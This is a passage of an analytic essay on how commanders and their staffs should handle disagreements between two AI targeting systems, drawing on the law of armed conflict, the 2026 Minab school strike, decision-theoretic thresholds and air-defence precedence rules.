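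The argument for resolving every disagreement about a target's status is that the duty to verify requires doing "everything" feasible. If A reports a civilian building, the staff has a specific reason to look again, and a second look often takes little time or effort. The ICRC's position gives this argument some support. It says that someone who relies solely on one system's output to decide that an object is a military objective is unlikely to have met the duty to assess all available information. It also recommends designing systems so that users can check the output against another source. If a force already has that other source and it contradicts the first, ignoring it is hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible.

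The reply is that an unreliable system shouldn't be able to block an attack based on a well-supported judgement. If system A wrongly labels 30% of military buildings as civilian, a force with 100 thoroughly confirmed targets would have to halt about 30 lawful attacks. Analysts checking those false alarms would have less time to check a building that really was a school. The enemy could also learn what triggers A's error and paint its ammunition stores to trigger it.

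One system's dissent is not a veto, but the people deciding on the attack still have a duty to consider it. The legal question is whether they remain in doubt after assessing what they know. A's dissent is part of that information, and its weight depends on the reason for it. If A classifies the compound as a food warehouse because its record is a year newer than B's, the dissent deserves great weight, and a staff that can't resolve the disagreement should presume civilian use where the presumption applies. If A bases its classification on the shape of the roof, and patrols and intercepted messages all indicate an ammunition store, a commander could reasonably proceed.

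If the staff doesn't know why the systems disagree or how often the dissenting one is wrong, it can't assume that the conflicting report is an error. It has to check by other means as far as time allows. If it dismisses system A as unreliable when A reports a school, it also can't cite A's agreement as verification when A reports a barracks.

Merging the systems' scores doesn't settle the legal question. Nobody has expressed the legal threshold as a number, so a combined probability of 0.7 can't be compared with it. The combined score also doesn't show whether the remaining 0.3 is the chance of a different military vehicle or of a bus full of people. Agreement between the systems isn't verification if both rely on the same old site record.

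### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, not by what investigators discovered later.

One origin of this standard is the 1948 Nuremberg trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway during a retreat because he expected Soviet troops to follow. They mostly didn't, but the American tribunal acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him at the time, even if he had misjudged it.

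In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a general who had besieged Sarajevo. To judge proportionality, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under this test, a commander's honest belief isn't enough if he formed it by neglecting information available to him.

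A commander who sees that A and B conflict, learns that B's record is older and orders a new photograph before deciding has probably met the standard, even if the decision turns out to be wrong. Approving the top 80 entries in an hour without opening the conflicts probably doesn't meet it, even if all 80 turn out to be military targets.

It is harder to say how much a reasonable commander must know about the software. The ICRC thinks users need some means of assessing a system's limits in the setting where they use it. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* goes further, arguing that once a force builds such a system into targeting, the duty to verify includes precautions to ensure the system is accurate and reliable. If that argument is right, much of the duty falls on the people who bought and fielded the system, because a commander can hardly test a model in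 the middle of a campaign.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Other counts are higher, including an Iranian figure of at least 175 cited by Human Rights Watch.

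The school building had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards naval base. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Amnesty International's finding, from satellite images, that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. US records still classed the site as a Guards facility.

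The Los Angeles Times reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database that informs targeting. The US military therefore held two conflicting descriptions of one building. The conflict was in reference data, not between the recommendations of two AI systems, and as far as anyone has established, the people who approved the strike never saw it.

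A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found no evidence of military use and considered the strike a war crime. The mission said US forces had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts judged the school to be the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The experts applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is lower than a criminal court's, and their findings aren't binding. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

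The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, whereas the American officials describe an uncorrected record. Both accounts could be true. Even if a commander had been there, the attackers would still have had to weigh the expected harm to civilians. About 260 pupils were in the school, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*.

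Iran also had a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, points out that an inquiry might find that the Iranian authorities failed to do so, since the school stood next to an obvious target. Under Protocol I, such a failure doesn't release the attacker from its own duties.

### What is known about the part played by AI

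The fullest account comes from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who spoke anonymously to reporters. They said that staff entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes instead of hours. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale intelligence, though it isn't clear why.

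Palantir said that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Völkerrechtsblog describes an internal report that attributes the misidentification to human error, not the technology. Both accounts can be true, because software can work as designed on a record that is ten years out of date.

It is still unknown whether Maven's software or a person put the school on the first-day list, and whether anyone would have stopped the strike if the 2019 note had appeared on the screen. The officials also blamed the rush to finalise targets and cuts to the staff who assess civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Those reviews weren't mandatory, and the officials couldn't say whether one would have led to a warning.

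Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning was general and doesn't establish what happened at Minab.

Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told reporters that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check could act as a second opinion, but it would catch a note like the analyst's only if it could read the database that held it.

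### Ignored warnings and later accountability

A recorded warning can be evidence that an apparently honest mistake was reckless, but only against people who knew of the warning. In September 2009 a German colonel at Kunduz, in Afghanistan, ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers that insurgents had hijacked. An informant had assured him that only insurgents were there. He declined the American aircrew's proposal to scatter the crowd first with a low pass. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. German federal prosecutors closed the case in 2010 because they found that he had believed no civilians were present. If an AI system had shown him a count of unarmed people around the tankers, that belief would have been much harder to defend.

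The Minab note is different because the people who approved the strike may have had no way to see it. That could help their legal position as individuals, but it doesn't obviously help that of the United States, which owned both databases and had years to connect them.

Accountability can take several forms, and each requires a different kind of proof:

- A war-crimes charge depends on the accused person's state of mind. The UN mission relied on recklessness, and Lawfare's analysis urges investigators to consider whether the conduct meets the standard of criminal intent. The statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which is harder to prove, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.
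- A US court-martial could try an officer for dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the military code. A legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026) calls this the more realistic route, since prosecutors would have to prove only that a duty existed and that someone culpably neglected it.
- A state can owe compensation for its forces' violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime. The UN mission called for full compensation for the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).

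If a logged dissent can later count against a commander, he may prefer not to have a second system, or may ask for a screen that merges the two outputs and hides their conflicts. This would not fully protect him, because the reasonable commander standard covers how he used the information available to him. A force that deliberately hides dissent from its officers also makes it harder to argue that it did everything feasible to verify its targets. And a record can protect a commander who took a warning seriously and had good grounds to overrule it.

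### What to record

Protocol I doesn't prescribe a file for each strike. But it requires commanders to prevent breaches and report them (Article 87), which is difficult if nobody can reconstruct a decision. The log of model versions, thresholds and scores that engineers need for a replay would show why A and B differed. Investigators would also need to know what people did about it:

- whether the conflict concerned status, civilian harm or priority
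- who saw it, and at what time
- what the staff checked, including the date when someone last reviewed the site record
- the expected military advantage and civilian harm, as the staff estimated them before the strike
- who decided, and the reason for following or overruling each system
- any new information that arrived between approval and impact

The reason for the decision matters most and takes only a sentence or two to record, such as "A's record is older, and a drone saw launch crews at the site this morning". Staff should write it before the strike, because hindsight can influence an explanation written afterwards.

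Unreleased records are of limited use to outsiders. The Pentagon began its full investigation of Minab in March, and officials say the report has been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest, though they had made no final decision on timing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon says the investigation is still under way.

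## What should the commander do?

US doctrine contains most parts of a procedure for handling a conflict between Systems A and B, but no public manual appears to put them together. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), a manual that the US services share on unplanned targets, has restricted distribution, so armed forces may have rules for such conflicts that outsiders can't read.

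Without a procedure for resolving disagreements between AI systems, people improvise. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answered questions with help from two AI agents. When the agents disagreed, people relied on their own knowledge or the agents' explanations, or chose at random.

The procedure below starts from steps that staffs already take and adds what a conflict between two systems seems to require.

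| Step | Established practice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Apply the legal limits | Lawyers and no-strike lists rule some targets out | Do this before comparing the systems' lists |
| 2. Ask whether the conflict changes the decision | Commanders set standards for when to attack | Compare both systems' probabilities with one threshold |
| 3. Find the stage where the systems part | Staffs validate targets before a strike | Check inputs, objects, identification and weights, in that order |
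| 4. Settle facts with new evidence | Intelligence staffs send sensors to confirm targets | Look for evidence that neither system has used |
| 5. Settle priorities with the commander | The commander approves the high-payoff target list | Use the commander's answer to correct the weights |
| 6. If the facts stay open, hold, collect more or find an option that works either way | Staffs don't attack targets that fall short of the target selection standards | Treat an unresolved conflict about identity as falling short |

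### Does the conflict change the decision?

Two lists of 100 targets can differ in many places without affecting what the force does next. If the force has weapons for three targets tonight and both systems put the same three at the top, the commander can settle the order of the other 97 later. The order of the top three doesn't matter either if three aircraft can attack at the same time.

When the systems disagree about a probability, the staff needs to know how sure the commander has to be before acting. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College Press study, Pfaff (2026) calls this the commander's action threshold and describes it as a function of risk. He gives no formula, but standard decision theory has one.

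Let p be the probability that the target is what the staff believes it to be. Let L1 be the loss if the force strikes and the target turns out to be something else, and L2 the loss if the force holds back from a real target. The expected loss from striking is (1 − p) × L1, and the expected loss from holding back is p × L2. Striking has the lower expected loss when:

p > L1 / (L1 + L2)

If the commander judges that wrongly striking is nine times as bad as wrongly holding back, the threshold is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), or 0.9.

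| A's estimate | B's estimate | Gap | What the estimates imply at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.03 | Both favour striking |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | A's favours striking, B's favours holding back |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Both favour holding back |
| 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.02 | A's favours striking, B's favours holding back |

The largest gap in the table does not affect the decision, so a staff that investigated the largest gaps first would waste time. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) reports a similar result from tests of ways to choose which of a language model's scores a person should review. Choosing scores only by how much the person and the model would probably disagree worked less well than also considering how much each score helped to predict the outcome.

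The formula also shows how much is at stake. If the loss from wrongly holding back is 1 and the loss from wrongly striking is 9, striking has an expected loss 0.5 lower than holding back when the true probability is 0.95, but 3 higher when it is 0.6. A commander who can't tell which estimate is right would have to be about 86% sure of A's for striking to be the better choice. With estimates of 0.91 and 0.89, the wrong choice adds only 0.1 to the expected loss, and avoiding that may not justify an analyst's time.

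The losses are judgements, and two commanders can reasonably set them differently. But a commander rarely needs to know their exact ratio. Probability estimates of 0.95 and 0.6 that a target is valid lead to different decisions whenever wrongly striking is between 1.5 and 19 times as bad as wrongly holding back. The staff can ask the commander whether the ratio falls in that range, which is easier to answer than what the exact ratio is.

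Legal limits override the formula, so a commander can use it to demand more certainty than the law requires but not to accept less. No estimate of military loss makes it lawful to attack a school, and a threshold of 0.9 doesn't satisfy the duty to verify.

The comparison also assumes that both systems' scores are calibrated. Even if both estimates are below the threshold, the combined probability may be above it. For example, if both systems give 0.85 from independent evidence and the prior probability was 0.5, the combined probability is 0.97.

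### Where do the systems part?

If the conflict does affect the decision, the staff can work through the stages of processing in order:

1. Inputs and versions. Do both systems have the feed up to the same minute and the same site records? Has either had a software update since they last agreed?
2. Objects. Do both show the same number of objects in the same places?
3. Identification. Do both give the objects the same labels and similar probabilities, including objects that scored below the reporting threshold?
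4. Weights. Do both score value, urgency and civilian risk in the same way, and give them the same importance?

The staff should compare the two systems' inputs first, because these are usually the quickest to check and correcting a difference can resolve the conflict. After any correction, the staff should run both systems again, since there may be another cause later in the processing.

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, draw a similar distinction for physicians who use diagnostic software. They imagine three breast-cancer patients. The physician copied the wrong treatment history from the first patient's file, and the software misread the second patient's images. In both cases, the remedy is to follow the side that made no error. For the third patient, the physician finds no cancer and the software finds an early tumour, and neither has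 made an obvious mistake. Only this case is a real disagreement that needs further judgement.

The staff can do these checks quickly only if the screens show enough information. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that automated identification must convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its users. A single score can hide the difference between them. A system might give a vehicle a 0.5 probability of being a launcher because a sharp image fits both a launcher and a truck, or because it has almost no data. Another image from the same angle would add little in the first case but might settle the question in the second.

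### Evidence that neither system used

The targeting cycle already includes sending sensors to confirm targets. According to Pfaff, the intelligence officer and the collection managers lead this work. When A and B disagree about what an object is, the staff also has to choose an observation whose result would depend on which system is right.

Suppose A reports a launcher, B reports a fuel truck, and the staff considers both equally likely.

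| Observation | Chance if it is a launcher | Chance if it is a fuel truck | Probability of a launcher after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heat camera shows a warm engine | 70% | 60% | 0.54 |
| A receiver picks up a launch crew's radio signals | 80% | 5% | 0.94 |

The warm engine is new evidence, but it hardly distinguishes the two explanations, whereas the radio signals do. If the receiver picks up nothing, the probability of a launcher falls to 0.17, so either result is useful.

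The staff should also list explanations that neither system proposed, such as a crane. Pfaff suggests writing down competing hypotheses, including the possibility that nothing unusual is going on, and having people score how well each one explains the evidence.

It may help to show the new evidence to an analyst who hasn't seen either system's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares the usual arrangement, in which people see an AI's recommendation before deciding, with one in which people and the AI judge separately and a person approves the final choice. People who see the recommendation first are poor at telling good advice from bad. An independent judgement avoids that problem, although an analyst who relies on the old site record a system used can still repeat its mistake.

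Collecting more intelligence won't settle some disputes, such as whether a launcher's crew will leave before dawn. Pfaff, using borrowed terms, calls these mysteries, as distinct from puzzles, which have an answer that more data can help find.

### Priorities that only the commander can settle

If the systems report the same facts but weight them differently, the staff should consult the commander's approved guidance. This includes the high-payoff target list and the attack guidance matrix, which specifies which targets to attack, how, when and with what effect. In the US Army, the fire support coordinator chairs the working group that develops both documents, so that officer is a natural choice to raise the conflict.

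Often the guidance will be too general, and the staff will have to ask the commander. It helps to ask about a specific choice, because few commanders could say whether urgency should have a weight of 0.2 or 0.4. For example, the staff could say, "We can hit the radar or the command post before the helicopters leave, but not both. Which would you rather leave standing?" The staff can then adjust the weights until both systems' recommendations match the answer.

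One answer doesn't determine every weight, because many combinations of weights could produce it. Three or four answers would narrow the range. The staff should also record when each answer expires, since a preference that suits tonight's flight may be wrong next week.

The commander may want to reconsider the goal as well as the order. Pfaff cites questions from the philosopher Douglas Walton about whether there are other ways to reach a goal, whether other goals deserve attention and what side effects success would have. If both systems rank ways to destroy a bridge, neither list will show that the commander's own force may need the bridge in two days.

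The commander doesn't have to follow either system, but should have a reason for overruling one. Kempt and colleagues argue that physicians can't reject a reasonable recommendation merely because they are in charge. The same standard suits a commander. If the radar threatens tonight's flight, the commander has a reason to overrule a system that ranks the depot first. Distrust of a system counts as a reason only if the staff knows how that system has performed.

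### When the facts stay open

If a sighting falls short of the target selection standards, the staff treats it as a sign that a target may be present and doesn't attack. The staff should treat an unresolved conflict about identity the same way, although this is an inference and the manuals may not require it.

*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), which observed critical-care clinicians using AI information, found that they also often managed uncertainty by gathering more information. One remarked that things often resolve if people "just hang on for a second". But unlike a patient under observation, a vehicle can drive away during the wait. A decision to hold therefore needs a deadline and a named person who will decide what to do when it passes, so that the delay doesn't settle the matter by default.

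The staff can also look for an option that is acceptable whichever system is right. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) gives a medical example. A 75-year-old patient has a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The software recommends a full dose of blood thinners, and the physician prefers to watch and wait. After seeing the recommendation, the physician might settle on a short course of the drug.

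A compromise between the two recommendations may not be safe. If system A identifies a target as a launcher and system B identifies it as a bus, a smaller bomb could still kill the passengers. The commander could instead move friendly troops out of the launcher's range, which would protect them if A is right and harm nobody if B is right.

### Seconds to decide

An air-defence crew may have less than a minute to respond, which leaves no time to compare versions or question the commander. It needs rules, set in advance, that specify which source prevails when two conflict.

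Air defence already uses similar rules. Under "weapons tight", a crew may fire only at aircraft it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it hasn't identified as friendly. Air-defence doctrine from the Joint Chiefs of Staff also defines engagement zones, which can give one type of weapon the main responsibility for a block of airspace. These rules divide authority among people and weapons, so it is an inference that they would also work for two pieces of software.

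*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes two opposite ways to combine a person's judgement with an algorithm's: confirm a decision only if both agree, or if either gives a positive answer. Both rules also work for two systems, and the better choice depends on what is in the sky.

Suppose 1,000 friendly aircraft and 10 enemy missiles pass a battery in a week. Each system misclassifies 1% of the aircraft and 1% of the missiles, and their errors are independent.

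| Rule for firing | Friendly aircraft the rule would fire on | Missiles it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Either system's "hostile" is enough | 20 | 0.001 |
| Both systems must report "hostile" | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Accepting either system's report would save a fifth of a missile engagement on average but lose 20 friendly aircraft. The rule is sensible if the battery's own side has no aircraft in the area. The stricter rule, which requires both systems to agree, is less effective when they make the same errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both systems would still misclassify about 5 friendly aircraft.

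A set of rules might look like this invented one:

| Task | Condition | What prevails |
|---|---|---|
| Order people to shelter | Any | Either system's warning |
| Fire at a ballistic missile | No friendly aircraft in the sector | Either system's report |
| Fire at an aircraft | Friendly aircraft in the sector | Nothing, unless both systems report "hostile" |
| Identify a drone | Fog | The system that uses radar, over the one that uses a camera |

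The set also needs a default, such as holding fire except in self-defence, for cases it doesn't cover. Every unit concerned needs the same set, because contradictory manuals contributed to the collision at Überlingen. Under the US Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), for example, a base commander with delegated authority may defend the base independently or as part of a wider air-defence system. If the base and the wider system had different precedence rules, they could treat the same aircraft differently.

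The better system to follow can depend on the conditions. Suppose System A is right in 80% of its yes-or-no conflicts with System B on clear days but in only 30% of them in fog. Out of 1,000 conflicts, half of them in fog, a crew that always follows A gets 550 right, while a crew that follows A on clear days and B in fog gets 750 right. Always following A would be simpler, and might be right for a while if tests show that A is the better system.

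A fixed favourite can also become outdated without anyone noticing. A software update or a new enemy decoy can change which system is better, but the crew won't find out if it ignores B. Pfaff cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention.

CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which forces may use decision-support systems, and that they prepare their forces to change the settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Commanders could set precedence rules in the same way, give them an expiry date and retest them after every update. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's student guide to joint targeting lists a "time-sensitive targeting decision matrix" among its products, which might be a suitable place to record the rules.

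### What checking costs

Commanders may object that this checking sacrifices the speed they bought the software for. The objection has some merit. Pfaff writes that when two sides are targeting each other, the side that completes the targeting cycle faster has the advantage. Unexpected targets are especially hard because nobody has assigned weapons to them or coordinated the strike.

But he also argues that a force gains its advantage by adapting faster than the enemy, not just by deciding faster. A quick strike on a decoy uses up a missile and may leave the staff believing that the real launcher is gone. Wrong strikes can also do far more harm than that. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports that a Pentagon manual warns in bold type that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions".

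The price of a check depends mainly on whether the target can get away. The action threshold compares striking with holding back for good, but a commander can often look again first. Suppose a second look would settle what the target is, and q is the chance that the target escapes in the meantime. Looking first has an expected loss of p × q × L2, which is lower than the expected loss from striking at once when:

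q < (1 − p) × L1 ÷ (p × L2)

At a ratio of nine to one and a probability of 0.95, a commander should look again at any target with less than a 47% chance of escaping, even if both systems are above the action threshold. At a probability of 0.99, the limit falls to 9%. These figures assume a perfect second look, and a less reliable one would lower them. Still, they suggest that speed is a weak argument against checking a building, since a building can't move.

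Analysts' time is also limited, and the staff can save much of the time this procedure takes by investigating only the conflicts that affect a decision. Suppose a staff has 100 targets for the day, the systems conflict on 20, and 6 of those conflicts affect a decision. At 15 minutes per check, investigating those 6 takes an hour and a half. Investigating all 20 takes five hours, and rechecking every target takes 25.

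Medical ethicists have had a similar debate about second opinions. In 2022, Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel proposed a "rule of disagreement" under which another physician must give an opinion if a diagnostic AI contradicts the physician in charge. The two physicians can exchange reasons, which neither can do with the software, and they can share responsibility for the decision.

Pozzi and colleagues object that waiting for another physician could harm the patient, because treatment for a clot in the lung works only if it comes promptly. They add that the other physician might recommend a third treatment, which would leave the hospital with more disagreement than before. They also criticise always deferring to the AI and letting people overrule it without guidance on when to do so. In their view, the right response depends on the kind of disagreement.

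For targeting, this suggests calling in another officer when there is time and the officer can add something, such as experience with that type of radar or access to another source. An officer who sees only the same two lists is likely to add little beyond another vote. Disagreement can also be unpleasant to work with. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), one physician complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", though some physicians reported that the AI made them think longer about a patient. These are participants' own accounts, so they don't show that the extra thought improved treatment.

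Pozzi and colleagues also point out that any procedure triggered by conflict, including this one, prompts no check when the systems agree, even though two systems can share a mistake. The staff should therefore reserve some checking time for a random sample of the targets on which the systems agree, and for any agreed target where a mistake would be especially serious.

### An evening with the radar, the command post and the depot

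At 18:00 a staff has one strike aircraft for the evening. Helicopters leave at 22:00 on a route past the enemy radar. System A ranks the command post first, the radar second and the depot third. System B puts the radar first and the command post second.

The lawyers confirm that none of the three targets is on the no-strike list. They ask for an estimate of civilian harm at the command post, which has the highest civilian risk. The conflict matters because only one aircraft is available and the systems recommend different targets for it.

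The inputs, software versions and site records match. Both systems show the same three objects and give the radar a 0.95 probability of being real. They differ in their weights, so the staff asks the commander. The commander wants the radar gone before the helicopters fly, so B's order stands for tonight.

At 19:30 a new image arrives. System A lowers its estimate for the radar to 0.6, because the shape resembles a known decoy, and B stays at 0.95. The systems now disagree about a fact. If the object is a decoy, the helicopters would fly past a working radar somewhere nearby, believing that the strike had destroyed it. The commander judges the losses as follows:

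| Option | Loss if the radar is real | Loss if it is a decoy | Expected loss at 0.95 | Expected loss at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike it and fly the planned route | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Cancel the flight | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Fly a longer route around the area | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Striking wrongly is worse than cancelling by 9, and cancelling wrongly is worse than striking by 1, so striking is better than cancelling only if the probability that the strike is right is above 0.9. The estimates fall on either side of that threshold.

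Neither system receives data from an aircraft that listens for radar transmissions, so the intelligence officer asks for that data. By 21:45 the aircraft has detected no transmissions. That proves little, because radar crews often switch their radars off to hide.

The commander chooses the longer route. This is only slightly worse than striking the radar if it is real, and far better if it is a decoy. The strike aircraft can go to the command post if the civilian harm estimate is finished and the estimated harm is acceptable. Otherwise, they can go to the depot. The radar stays on tomorrow's list as unconfirmed, with both scores and the reason for not striking it.
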